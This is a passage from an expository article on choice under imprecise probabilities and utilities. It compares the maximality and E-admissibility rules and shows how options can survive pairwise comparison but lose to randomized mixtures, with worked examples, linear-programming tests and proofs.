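# Randomized acts and mixtures in choice with preference gaps

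## What are preference gaps, and which options do the standard choice rules permit?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options when it may not know how each will turn out. In the standard version, the agent has one probability function, which measures how likely each state of the world is, and one utility function, which measures how good each outcome is. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Expected utility puts all the options in a single ranking, and on this theory a rational agent chooses an option ranked highest.

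Real agents often seem to lack such a ranking. Someone may prefer neither of two options without regarding them as equally good. This lack of preference is a preference gap if it persists when one of the options gets slightly better or slightly worse. An agent with gaps can't always follow the advice to take the best option, because there may not be one. Decision theorists have proposed several replacements for that advice, of which maximality and E-admissibility matter most here. The two rules often agree, but they disagree about certain compromise options that no single rival beats, though a lottery over the rivals does.

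### Telling a gap from indifference

In a much-discussed example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better to her than the other. Suppose the legal career improves slightly, say through a higher salary. If she had been indifferent, she would have to prefer the improved legal career, just as a banknote plus a penny is better than an identical banknote alone. But she may well still find neither career better, in which case she had a preference gap between them.

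The philosopher Ruth Chang named this reasoning the Small Improvement Argument. Suppose neither X nor Y is better than the other, and X+ is slightly better than X. If X and Y were equally good, X+ would also be better than Y. So if X+ is not better than Y, X and Y are not equally good. The version about preferences predates the debate about careers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, Duncan Luce published a form of it in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974.

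A pattern of choices can distinguish a preference gap from indifference, though a single choice can't. A behaviourist might object that the distinction is empty, because the person has to pick one career in the end, and an observer can say that she liked whichever she picks at least as much as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) answers that the small-improvement test is itself a test of behaviour: a small bonus breaks a tie between options to which the agent is indifferent, but it need not move an agent with a gap.

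Other critics accept the pattern but explain it differently. Perhaps one career is better and the person can't tell which. John Broome thinks "better" is vague, like "bald", so that it is indeterminate which career is better. Chang holds that the careers stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". These disputes are mostly about how the careers compare in value, and a theory of choice can leave much of them open, because someone who thinks the careers are on a par, or that the comparison is indeterminate, still has to choose.

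### Unsettled beliefs and unsettled values

Some preference gaps come from beliefs. Take a coin of unknown bias and two bets, one that pays 1 on heads and one that pays 1 on tails. An agent with no evidence about the bias may decline to settle on any probability of heads. Its beliefs then form a credal set, the set of probability functions it leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. Some members favour the bet on heads and others the bet on tails, and adding a penny to the bet on heads won't change the minds of those who are confident of tails.

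Other gaps come from values. The would-be lawyer may know exactly what each career would be like but not have settled how much she values music relative to income. Several utility functions then fit her attitudes equally well. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, traces the first kind of imprecision to a lack of information and the second to a lack of experience, and notes that reflection can't make up for either.

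A valuation is a probability function and a utility function that together agree with all the agent's preferences. An agent without gaps needs only one valuation, while an agent with gaps has several. When beliefs and values are both unsettled, the philosopher Isaac Levi's rule is to pair every probability function the agent leaves open with every utility function it leaves open (Levi 1999, *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*). The agent prefers X to Y when every valuation gives X the higher expected utility, and is indifferent when every valuation gives both the same. It has a gap when some valuations put X higher and others put Y higher.

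A small improvement to X may not close the gap. Suppose the expected utility of X minus that of Y ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 across the agent's valuations. Improving X by 0.1 on every valuation shifts the range to −0.4 to 0.6. Some of the differences are still negative, so the agent still doesn't prefer X. The improvement would have to be more than 0.5 for the agent to prefer X. Under indifference, the difference is zero on every valuation, so any improvement is enough. Gaps therefore have a size, and "slightly" in the definition means slightly relative to that size.

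Levi distinguishes this agent from one that doesn't know its own mind. A "strict Bayesian", in Levi's terms, is committed to a single probability even when he can't say what it is. He may report a range, but the range describes his ignorance of a number he takes himself to have. An agent with a credal set may know its own attitudes perfectly well and judge that the evidence doesn't single out one number.

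Levi also wanted the set of probability functions to contain every weighted average of its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, his reason was that an agent torn between two functions should not rule out the possible compromises between them. This requirement is controversial, since two events can be independent under both functions but not under their average. Suppose two independent events each have a probability of 1/3 under one function and 2/3 under the other. The equal average gives each event a probability of 1/2 but gives both together 5/18, where independence would require 1/4. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) does not impose the requirement.

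### Menus, mixtures and Independence

A menu is the set of options available in one decision. A mixture is a lottery with stated chances whose prizes are options on the menu. For example, a fair coin toss that gives X on heads and Y on tails is a mixture of X and Y. The convex hull of a menu is the menu together with every mixture of its options. A mixture of available options may not itself be available, so the menu and its convex hull are in general different sets.

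On any valuation, the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its prizes, weighted by their chances. For example, a lottery that gives X with chance 0.3 and Y with chance 0.7 has an expected utility of 0.3 times that of X plus 0.7 times that of Y.

From this follows a principle called Independence: X is preferred to Y exactly when a mixture of X with Z is preferred to the same mixture of Y with Z. If someone prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo, she should also prefer a ticket that gives an even chance of Rome or Lisbon to one that gives an even chance of Oslo or Lisbon. To see why agents with several valuations satisfy it, let α be the chance of getting X in the first mixture and Y in the second, with α above zero. The Z parts are the same on both sides and cancel, so under any one valuation

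EU(mixture with X) − EU(mixture with Y) = α × [EU(X) − EU(Y)].

The two differences always have the same sign, so X ranks above Y on every valuation exactly when the first mixture ranks above the second on every valuation. Preference gaps are therefore consistent with Independence, but they violate completeness, the assumption that any two options are either ranked or tied.

### Three options

Let option A score (1, 0), option B (0, 1) and option C (0.4, 0.4). In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues use these numbers to compare choice rules.

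On the first reading, the two numbers are payoffs in two states of the world. A yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, B does the opposite, and C yields 0.4 in both. The agent's utilities are settled, but its credal set contains every probability for the first state from 0.25 to 0.75. For example, it might know only that an urn of 100 balls contains at least 25 black balls and at least 25 white ones. If p is the probability of the first state, the expected utilities are p for A, 1 − p for B, and 0.4 for C.

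| Probability of the first state | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

The numbers can also be the scores that two utility functions assign, with no uncertainty about the world. A might be the legal career, B the musical one and C a job that combines a bit of both. The first function gives A a score of 1, B a score of 0 and C a score of 0.4, so C is two-fifths of the way up from B to A. The second gives A a score of 0, B a score of 1 and C a score of 0.4, so C is two-fifths of the way up from A to B. The agent also leaves open every weighted average of the two functions. If w is the weight on the first function, A scores w, B scores 1 − w and C scores 0.4, as before, except that w now ranges from 0 to 1.

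An option is maximal, or undominated, when no other option on the menu is preferred to it. All three options are maximal here. At a probability of 0.25, C is worth 0.4 and A is worth 0.25, so A is not preferred to C. At 0.75, C is better than B by the same margin, so B is not preferred to C. C is not preferred to A or B, because each is better than C somewhere in the range. The valuations are evenly split between A and B, so neither is preferred to the other. On the second reading, the spread of valuations is wider, but all three options are still maximal. Peter Walley endorsed maximality in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, and Levi notes that the term comes from Amartya Sen's work on social choice.

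An option is E-admissible ("E" for expectation) when some single valuation ranks it at least as high as every other option on the menu. A qualifies because it comes first whenever p is 0.5 or more, and B because it does so whenever p is 0.5 or less. C does not qualify, because either p or 1 − p is at least 0.5, so A or B always scores at least 0.5 against C's 0.4. The results are again the same if the numbers are utility weights, or if the agent leaves open only the two extreme valuations. The rule is due to Levi, who gave an early statement of his approach in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974).

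Both rules only reject options, and if several are left, the model doesn't contain enough information to choose between them, as Decadt and colleagues say of choice rules in general. A stricter rule would often leave the agent with no permitted option. If the agent could choose only an option that is at least as good as every other according to all its valuations, it could choose none of A, B and C.

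Schervish and colleagues also consider a more cautious rule, which ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over the credal set. The lowest value is 0.25 for A and B and 0.4 for C, so this rule selects only C, the safe option and the only one that E-admissibility excludes. The rule's weakness is that its ranking violates Independence.

### One rival at a time, or all at once

Every E-admissible option is maximal. If X is E-admissible, some valuation ranks it at least as high as every other option on the menu. No other option then has a higher expected utility than X under all valuations, so none is preferred to X. The converse is false, because C is maximal but not E-admissible.

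For X to be maximal, there must be, for each rival, some valuation under which X does at least as well as that rival. This can be a different valuation for each rival. For example, C does at least as well as A when the first state has a low probability, and at least as well as B when it has a high one. For X to be E-admissible, there must be a single valuation under which X does at least as well as every rival. When the menu has only two options, X has one rival and the two requirements are the same, so the rules can disagree only when there are three or more options.

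As a result, an agent that follows E-admissibility may choose C from the menu of A and C or the menu of B and C, but not when all three are available. This can't happen under maximality, which permits an option on a combined menu if it permits that option on each of the separate menus. A strict Bayesian will find the pattern unacceptable, because under any one probability C is worse than A or worse than B, so the agent should reject C in at least one of the pairs. Levi doesn't think the pattern is irrational, because an agent that chooses C over A is acting on one of the valuations it leaves open, which doesn't commit it to anything about B.

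He also objects to maximality. In one example, a gamble pays 55 in one state and loses 45 in the other, a second gamble reverses these payoffs, and refusing both pays 0. The credal set contains every probability from 0 to 1. Whatever the probability, the expected values of the two gambles add up to 10, so at least one gamble is worth 5 or more and refusing is never best. If the gain is instead 45 and the loss 55, the expected values add up to −10, and refusing is best whenever the probability of the first state is between 0.45 and 0.55. E-admissibility therefore rules out refusing in the first case and permits it in the second. Maximality permits all three options in both cases, because there is a gap between every pair.

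Levi considers this insensitivity a serious defect because the change in payoffs is plainly relevant to whether refusing is sensible. The same insensitivity appears if C's score rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Every pair still has a gap, but C is now the best option for probabilities strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, so it becomes E-admissible. A defender of maximality can answer that an agent who takes C when it scores 0.4 has passed over nothing that it prefers, which is true as long as the menu contains only A, B and C.

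The disagreement also does not depend on the symmetry of these examples. *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) gives an example with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. Maximality permits four of them, and E-admissibility permits three. The fourth bet pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. E-admissibility excludes it because, at every probability in the range, the best of the other bets has an expected payoff of at least 2.4. Maximality permits it because no single bet is better across the whole range. One of the others is best at low probabilities of heads, another in the middle and a third at high ones.

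## How can an option survive every one-to-one comparison and still lose to a mixture?

If an agent has a single valuation, an option that survives every one-to-one comparison can't lose to a mixture. A mixture is worth the average of its prizes, and an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. So if a mixture is worth more than X, at least one of its prizes is too, and the agent would have found that prize by comparing X with the other options one at a time. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, note that theorists often use this fact to argue that randomizing doesn't benefit someone who maximizes expected utility.

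With several valuations, the argument still holds on each one separately, but the prize worth more than X may be A on one valuation and B on another. Then neither A nor B is preferred to X, yet a mixture of the two may be.

### Why a coin toss beats C

A pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, B does the opposite, and C pays 0.4 in both. The probability of the first state lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If the agent tosses a fair coin and takes A on heads and B on tails, the agent has an even chance of receiving 1 in either state, so the mixture scores (0.5, 0.5). For example, if A is a bet on drawing a black ball from the urn and B a bet on drawing a white one, an agent who chooses the colour by coin toss has an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

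The mixture is worth 0.5 on every valuation and C is worth 0.4, so the mixture is preferred to C. The table compares A, B and the mixture with C.

| Probability of the first state | A minus C | B minus C | Even mixture minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.1 |

At a probability of 0.25, A is worth 0.15 less than C, but B is worth 0.35 more than C. The mixture averages these two differences, so it is worth 0.1 more than C. At 0.75, the values of A and B are swapped, and the mixture is still worth 0.1 more than C.

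The coin doesn't have to be fair. Let α be the chance of A and p the probability of the first state. The mixture is then worth αp + (1 − α)(1 − p). On a graph against p this is a straight line, so its lowest value is at one end of the range:

At p = 0.25, the mixture is worth 0.75 − 0.5α.
At p = 0.75, the mixture is worth 0.25 + 0.5α.

Both values exceed 0.4 exactly when α is strictly between 0.3 and 0.7. With α at 0.2, the mixture depends too much on B and is worth only 0.35 when p is 0.75.

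The numbers can also be scores on two utility functions, as with the legal career, the musical career and the job that combines them. A lottery that gives the legal career with chance α, and otherwise the musical career, scores α on one function and 1 − α on the other. Both scores exceed 0.4 only when α is between 0.4 and 0.6. This range is narrower than before because each career scores 0 on one function, whereas A and B were each worth at least 0.25 throughout the credal set.

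On either reading, C is mixture-dominated, meaning that some mixture is preferred to it although no single option is. Troffaes uses the averaging argument above to show that this can't happen to an E-admissible option. If some valuation ranks X at least as high as every other option, it also ranks X at least as high as every average of them.

### How good C has to be

Schervish and colleagues draw the three options as lines on a graph of expected utility against the probability of the first state. A's line rises and B's falls, and they cross where probability and expected utility are both 0.5. The higher of the two lines at each point forms a V, with the crossing at the bottom. C's line is flat at 0.4, below the V everywhere, so C is never the best option. But it crosses A's line at a probability of 0.4 and B's at 0.6, so neither A nor B is better than C at every probability.

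Every mixture of A and B is also a straight line, and it passes through the point where A and B cross, since they are worth the same there. Raising the chance of A brings the line's slope closer to A's. C is mixture-dominated because some of these lines stay above C everywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

Suppose C has a constant utility of c instead of 0.4, which moves its line up or down. A and B each have a lowest expected utility of 0.25 in the range. If c is below 0.25, both are preferred to C, and the agent doesn't need a mixture to reject it. C is maximal once c reaches 0.25, and becomes E-admissible when its line reaches the bottom of the V, at 0.5. For c from 0.25 up to but not including 0.5, C is mixture-dominated.

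The range of mixtures that beat C narrows as c rises. The two conditions on α are now 0.75 − 0.5α > c and 0.25 + 0.5α > c, so α must lie between 2c − 0.5 and 1.5 − 2c. When c is 0.25, any genuine mixture of A and B beats C. When c is 0.49, the chance of A must be between 0.48 and 0.52, and when c is 0.5, even the fair coin only ties with C.

If the credal set is symmetric around 0.5, only the lower threshold depends on how unsettled the agent's beliefs are. If the agent learns that the urn contains at least 45 balls of each colour, the probability of black lies between 0.45 and 0.55. A and B are then each worth at least 0.45, so the agent prefers both to the original C. The band of mixture-dominated scores narrows to the range from 0.45 to 0.5. With no information about the urn, the band would start at 0.

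### Uneven mixtures

An even mixture is the best one against C because the example is symmetric. Jansen and colleagues discuss a variant in which the probability of the first state lies between 0.3 and 0.8. The menu also has a fourth option, D, which pays 0.6 in the first state and 11/35 (about 0.31) in the second. All four options are maximal, but only A and B are E-admissible.

The fair coin no longer beats every option that isn't E-admissible. At a probability of 0.8, the coin is worth 0.5 and D is worth about 0.54. A mixture that beats D has to give A a chance of between 4/7 and 3/4. If the chance is 9/14, about 64%, the mixture is worth about 0.04 more than D whatever the probability.

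Jansen and colleagues use this example to illustrate a rule that lies between maximality and E-admissibility. They treat the credal set as a committee of experts. Under their rule, as under maximality, a different expert can support an option against each rival, but the rule limits how far apart those experts' probabilities can be.

D is at least as good as A only for an expert with a probability of at most 0.44, and at least as good as B only for one with a probability of at least 0.53. C requires experts at 0.3 and 0.6, the first because D is better than C at every probability above 0.3. D therefore passes the intermediate rule with a much tighter limit than C does, and Jansen and colleagues suggest this is a reason to prefer D. A measure based on mixtures also ranks D above C, since the best mixture beats C by 0.1 and D by only 0.04.

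An option can also survive every one-to-one comparison and still lose to a mixture when the menu has no symmetry, as in Troffaes's example of six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7.

| Option | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Maximal | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | no | no |
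| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | yes | no |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | no | no |

Option 2 has the highest expected payoff when the probability of heads is below 0.4, option 3 when it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and option 1 above that. Troffaes points out that a lottery with a 20% chance of option 2 and an 80% chance of option 3 is better than option 5 across the whole range. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on heads and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 on tails, which beats option 5 by 0.05 either way. A lottery between options 2 and 3 beats option 5 across the whole range only if the chance of option 2 is between about 12% and 23%. An even mixture would be worth only 1.95 at the top of the range, compared with 2.35 for option 5.

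Only option 5 is preferred to option 4, because it pays 2.35 while option 4 is worth at most 2.3. Options 2 and 3 are not preferred to option 4, which is slightly better than option 3 when the probability of heads is 0.28 and slightly better than option 2 when it is 0.7. Maximality therefore rules out option 4 only because the menu contains option 5, which is itself mixture-dominated. Without option 5, option 4 would be maximal, but the 20/80 lottery would still beat it.

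### A test for mixture-dominance

With two states, it is easy to find a winning mixture by drawing lines. With more states or options, one can use linear programming, which means choosing numbers to make a linear quantity as large as possible under linear constraints. Many software packages solve such problems quickly.

Suppose the agent's utilities are settled and its credal set is a polygon, or its counterpart in more dimensions, with corners numbered 1 to K. For the coin, the corners are the probabilities 0.28 and 0.7. Let X be the option under test, O₁ to Oₙ all the options on the menu, and EUₖ expected utility at corner k. The programme chooses a chance λᵢ for each option and a margin t:

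Maximize t, subject to

λ₁EUₖ(O₁) + … + λₙEUₖ(Oₙ) − EUₖ(X) ≥ t for every corner k,

where no λᵢ is negative and they add up to 1.

The constraints make t no larger than the mixture's smallest advantage over X at any corner of the credal set. Checking the corners is enough because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so the smallest advantage over the whole set occurs at a corner. If the largest possible t is above zero, the mixture that achieves it is preferred to X. The largest t is never below zero, because the mixture can consist of X alone. For option 5 in the coin example, the programme gives the 20/80 lottery and a margin of 0.05.

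A positive margin shows that X loses to a mixture, but some single option might also be preferred to X. X is mixture-dominated in the strict sense only if it is also maximal.

Every linear programme of this kind has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts a weight μₖ on each corner instead of a chance on each option:

Minimize s, subject to

μ₁[EU₁(Oᵢ) − EU₁(X)] + … + μ_K[EU_K(Oᵢ) − EU_K(X)] ≤ s for every option Oᵢ,

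where no μₖ is negative and they add up to 1.

Averaging the corners with these weights gives a single probability function. Solving the dual therefore means finding the probability function at which the best option on the menu has the smallest lead over X. For option 5, the weights are 5/7 on the corner at 0.28 and 2/7 on the corner at 0.7, which average to a probability of 0.4. At that probability, options 2 and 3 are both worth 2.4 and option 1 is worth 1.6. The best option leads option 5 by 0.05 there, and by more everywhere else in the range.

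If the optimal value is zero, no option does better than X at the probability function that the dual finds. X is then E-admissible, provided the agent leaves open every average of the corners. So the calculation finds either a mixture that beats X or a valuation on which X is among the best options. This result is a special case of a general theorem about the two choice rules.

Statisticians call a probability function a least favourable prior if it makes the best achievable expected utility as low as possible. The dual solution is a least favourable prior for a decision problem in which each option's payoff is its advantage over X. *Decision Theory Meets Linear Optimization Beyond Computation* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2017) presents linear programmes for finding such priors.

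Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, give a programme of the same form but use it to find the mixture with the highest minimum expected utility over the credal set. Subtracting X's payoff from every option's payoff in each state turns their programme into the test above. With m states, a credal set can have as many as m! corners, which is more than 3.6 million for ten states. Their second version of the programme avoids listing the corners by working directly with the bounds on expectations that define the credal set.

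### The computing cost of the two rules

Someone who only wants to know whether X is E-admissible can search for the valuation directly. Utkin and Augustin do this by solving one linear programme for each option on the menu.

Testing for maximality takes more programmes than testing for E-admissibility, even though it only compares options in pairs. Each ordered pair needs its own small programme to find out whether one option is better than the other throughout the credal set, and Troffaes counts n² − n of them for n options. With 256 options, maximality needs 65,280 programmes, compared with 256 for E-admissibility, although each of those 256 is larger because it has a constraint for every rival.

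Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, reduce the work of finding the maximal options by first ranking all the options by expected value under one probability function from the credal set. The top option is E-admissible and therefore maximal. A lower-ranked option can't be preferred to a higher-ranked one, because its expected value under that function is no higher. Each option needs comparing only with those above it, which halves the maximum to 32,640 programmes for 256 options. The algorithm also stops each comparison once the sign of the answer is determined, without computing the exact value.

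The 2017 method by Jansen and colleagues uses one programme per option to test whether that option is maximal. The option may need a different probability function against each rival, so the programme has to find them all at once. With 256 options and 64 states, it has 16,384 variables. Nakharutai and colleagues compared this method, an older pairwise algorithm and their own on randomly generated menus of up to 256 options, and theirs was the fastest in every scenario. They also tried first removing any option whose highest expected utility was below another option's lowest. This helped the method of Jansen and colleagues but not the pairwise ones.

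Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that E-admissibility takes much more computation than maximality. The conclusions differ because he represents uncertainty with belief functions, which spread weight over sets of states as well as single states. The lowest expected value of the difference between two options is then a sum in which each set contributes its weight times the lowest difference within it. Checking maximality therefore needs only arithmetic, while checking E-admissibility still needs a linear programme for each option. Denœux suggests finding the maximal options first and running the programme only on those, which is safe because every E-admissible option is maximal.

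### The same fact in optimization and game theory

In multi-objective optimization, a designer wants to do well on several measures at once, such as cost and safety. A design is Pareto-optimal if no other design does better on one measure without doing worse on another. A Pareto-optimal design is supported if it maximizes some weighted sum of the measures, and unsupported otherwise.

If A, B and C are designs scored on two measures, C is an unsupported Pareto-optimal point. On a graph with one measure on each axis, C lies just inside the straight line from A to B. Neither A nor B beats C on both measures, but points near the middle of the line do. A designer who maximizes a weighted sum of the scores will never find C, whatever the weights. She can find it by, for example, requiring a score of at least 0.3 on the second measure and then maximizing the first. A fails the requirement, and C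 beats B on the first measure by 0.4 to 0. Designers may have good reason to want such points, since a mixture of two bridges can't always be built.

The example can also be read as a game in which A, B and C are one player's strategies and the other player's choice determines the state. C is not a best reply to any belief the first player could hold about that choice, and the even mixture of A and B does better than C against either choice. The economist David Pearce proved in 1984 that, in a two-player game with finitely many strategies, a strategy is not a best reply to any belief exactly when some strategy or mixture of strategies does strictly better against everything the other player might do. A player who checked only whether a single strategy dominates C would fail to rule it out.

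With three or more players, Pearce's lemma requires the assumption that a player may believe her opponents' choices are correlated. If she has to treat their choices as independent, a strategy can fail to be a best reply to any belief even though no mixture beats it. This is because averaging two beliefs under which the choices are independent can produce one under which they aren't. Levi's requirement on credal sets is controversial for the same reason.

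## When do mixtures make the two choice rules agree?

Maximality permits C from the menu of A, B and C only because the coin toss between A and B that beats C isn't on the menu. If the menu also contained every mixture of A and B, maximality would reject C, as E-admissibility already does. Peter Walley proved a general result in his 1991 book (Theorem 3.9.5, as Schervish and colleagues report it): if a menu contains all its mixtures and the credal set is closed and convex, an option is maximal exactly when it is E-admissible.

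Levi requires credal sets to be convex, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their members. A closed set contains its boundary. For example, the probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75 form a closed set if 0.25 and 0.75 are included. Schervish and colleagues assume that utilities are settled, so valuations differ only in their probabilities.

Levi accepts the theorem but thinks that menus containing all their mixtures are the exception. If every menu contained them, he writes, his dispute with the defenders of maximality would be a matter of formulation, but nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. The theorem still applies to menus without mixtures in one way. If the credal set is closed and convex, E-admissibility rejects exactly those options that lose to some option or mixture, whether or not that mixture is available.

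### A proof for finite menus

Suppose there are finitely many states, and the menu consists of finitely many single options, O₁ to Oₙ, and all their mixtures. Every E-admissible option is maximal on any menu, so only the converse needs a proof. To prove it, we can show that if an option X is not E-admissible, the agent prefers some mixture to it.

Take one probability function p from the credal set and list how far each single option leads X under p:

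v(p) = (EU_p(O₁) − EU_p(X), …, EU_p(Oₙ) − EU_p(X)).

X is among the best options under p exactly when no entry in the list is positive. The list can omit mixtures because a mixture's lead over X is a weighted average of the entries. Since X is not E-admissible, the list has a positive entry for every p in the credal set.

Each list is a point in n-dimensional space. Let V be the set of these points for all p in the credal set, and let N be the set of all points with no positive entry. Then V and N have no point in common.

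The proof uses the convexity of the credal set to show that V is convex. Averaging two probability functions averages their lists, and the credal set contains the averaged function. V is also closed and bounded because the credal set is. N is convex and closed whatever the agent's beliefs are.

If two closed convex sets have no point in common and one of them is bounded, a flat surface fits between them without touching either. This is the separating hyperplane theorem, and in two dimensions the surface is a straight line. It gives weights λ₁ to λₙ and a number c such that

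λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ > c for every point in V, and
λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ < c for every point in N.

The point whose entries are all zero is in N and makes the sum zero, so c is positive. No weight can be negative, because N contains points with one entry far below zero and zeros elsewhere, and a negative weight on that entry would push the sum above c. The weights can't all be zero, because the sum is positive on V. Dividing the weights by their total therefore turns them into probabilities.

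With these chances, the weighted sum is the lead of a mixture over X. It is positive for every p in the credal set, so the agent prefers the mixture to X. Only the next step needs the assumption about the menu, because the mixture has to be on the menu to stop X from being maximal.

For C, the list of leads is (p − 0.4, 0.6 − p), leaving out C's lead over itself. As p goes from 0.25 to 0.75, this point moves along the segment from (−0.15, 0.35) to (0.35, −0.15). At least one coordinate is always positive, so the segment misses N, the quadrant in which neither is. A line that gives both coordinates equal weight separates the segment from N, and those weights are the fair coin's probabilities. Tilting the line while still separating the two gives the other winning mixtures, which choose A with probability between 0.3 and 0.7.

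Schervish and colleagues also prove that the winning mixture can consist entirely of E-admissible options. For every p, the best single option under p leads X, and that option is E-admissible because it is best under p. The lists would therefore still always have a positive entry if they included only E-admissible options. In Troffaes's example of six bets, the lottery that beats option 5 uses only options 2 and 3, which are both E-admissible.

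Pearce's lemma about strategies that are never a best reply is the special case in which the credal set contains every probability function. Pearce used John von Neumann's minimax theorem in place of the separation step. In the relevant game, a chooser picks a mixture, an opponent picks p, and the chooser wins the mixture's lead over X. If X is not E-admissible, a chooser who sees p first can win at least some fixed positive amount, whatever p is. By the minimax theorem, she can guarantee the same amount even if she must choose her mixture before seeing p. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, point out that von Neumann's theorem doesn't extend to infinite games, but that a later theorem by Kindler covers infinite state spaces and infinite closed menus.

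### Strict and weak dominance

One option strictly dominates another if it pays more in every state. It weakly dominates the other if it pays at least as much in every state and more in at least one. In Pearce's case the winning mixture strictly dominates X by at least some fixed margin. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that this result is stronger than weak dominance, the standard in Abraham Wald's classic theorems about statistical decisions.

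The difference matters when an agent leaves open that some state has probability 0. Suppose X yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, while Y yields 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Y weakly dominates X. But if the credal set includes a probability of 1 for the first state, X and Y tie on that valuation. X is then E-admissible, and also maximal because Y is not better on every valuation.

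Walley's own definition of maximality excludes weakly dominated options, so it rejects X. If only one of the two rules has this extra condition, they can disagree even on a menu that contains all its mixtures. Troffaes avoids the problem by removing weakly dominated options before he applies either rule. The problem also disappears if every probability function in the credal set gives every state positive probability, because Y is then better than X on every valuation.

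### A credal set with part of its edge missing

Suppose an agent learns that the probability p of the first state is more than 0.4 and at most 0.75. A is better than C at every probability in this set, so the agent prefers A. But A's lead is p − 0.4, which can be arbitrarily small. The cautious rule that compares lowest expected utilities therefore doesn't distinguish A from C, because the lower limit of expected utility is 0.4 for both.

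Maximality and E-admissibility both reject C from the menu of A and C here. With three states, however, a missing piece of the boundary can make them disagree even when the menu contains every mixture. Schervish and colleagues show this with three acts:

F = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), G = (1, 0, 0), H = (−1.8, 1.2, 0.2).

The states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The probability functions with p₁ at most 1/3 and p₂ at most 2p₁ form a triangle, with p₂ equal to 2p₁ along one side. The credal set is this triangle without the part of that side where p₁ is 0.2 or less. The missing part runs up to and includes the point D = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). (The paper misprints D as (0.2, 0.2, 0.4), which doesn't add up to 1.) The set is still convex, because no average of its members lies on the missing part.

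F is worth 0.2, G is worth p₁, and H is worth 0.2 − 2p₁ + p₂. H is worth more than F only if p₂ exceeds 2p₁, which never happens in the triangle. H ties with F only where p₂ equals 2p₁, and at every such point in the credal set, p₁ is above 0.2, so G beats them both. H is therefore not E-admissible. All three acts would tie at D, but the agent has ruled D out.

| Probabilities of the three states | In the credal set? | F | G | H | Even mixture of F and G |
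|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.19, 0.71) | yes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | yes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The even mixture of F and G loses to H in the first row, and every other mixture fails too. Let α be the chance of F. The mixture's lead over H is

(3 − α)p₁ − p₂ − 0.2(1 − α),

which comes to (1 − α)(p₁ − 0.2) on the side where p₂ equals 2p₁. If α is less than 1, this is negative on the part of the side below D. That part is missing, but the lead is also negative at points close to it inside the triangle, and those points do belong to the credal set. If α equals 1, the mixture is just F, which ties with H in the third row. Giving H some chance in the mixture shrinks the lead without changing its sign. H is therefore maximal even with every mixture on the menu.

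In the proof, V is no longer closed. The only line separating V from N puts all the weight on F, and V touches that line.

Adding D to the credal set would make H E-admissible, but it would not change maximality's verdicts on any menu, because no comparison between two acts can depend on D. Suppose an agent preferred one act to another until D was added. The two acts would then tie at D, and the line of probability functions at which they tie could not enter the triangle's interior. Since D lies in the middle of a side, that line would have to run along the side. The acts would then also tie at points that were already in the set, so the agent could not have had the preference before D was added.

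The rules disagree about H only when its payoff in the second state is exactly 1.2. If the payoff were slightly lower, the agent would prefer F to H, and both rules would reject H. If it were slightly higher, H would be best at some points of the credal set near D, and both rules would permit it.

### Open credal sets

Schervish and colleagues prove that the two rules also agree when the set is open, meaning that it contains none of its boundary, provided the menu consists of finitely many options and their mixtures. The disagreement in the example of F, G and H depends on the set containing only part of its boundary.

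The surface between V and N may now touch the boundary of V, but V doesn't contain its boundary. A mixture's lead over X changes linearly with the probabilities, so if it is zero at some point in an open set, it is either zero throughout the set or negative on one side of that point. When the menu has finitely many single options, there is always a surface for which the lead is not zero throughout. The resulting mixture is better than X at every point of the credal set, though the margin may shrink towards zero near the boundary.

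With infinitely many options the result fails. Schervish and colleagues give a menu with two states and one act for each angle θ from 0 to 45 degrees. If p is the probability of the first state, the act for θ is worth

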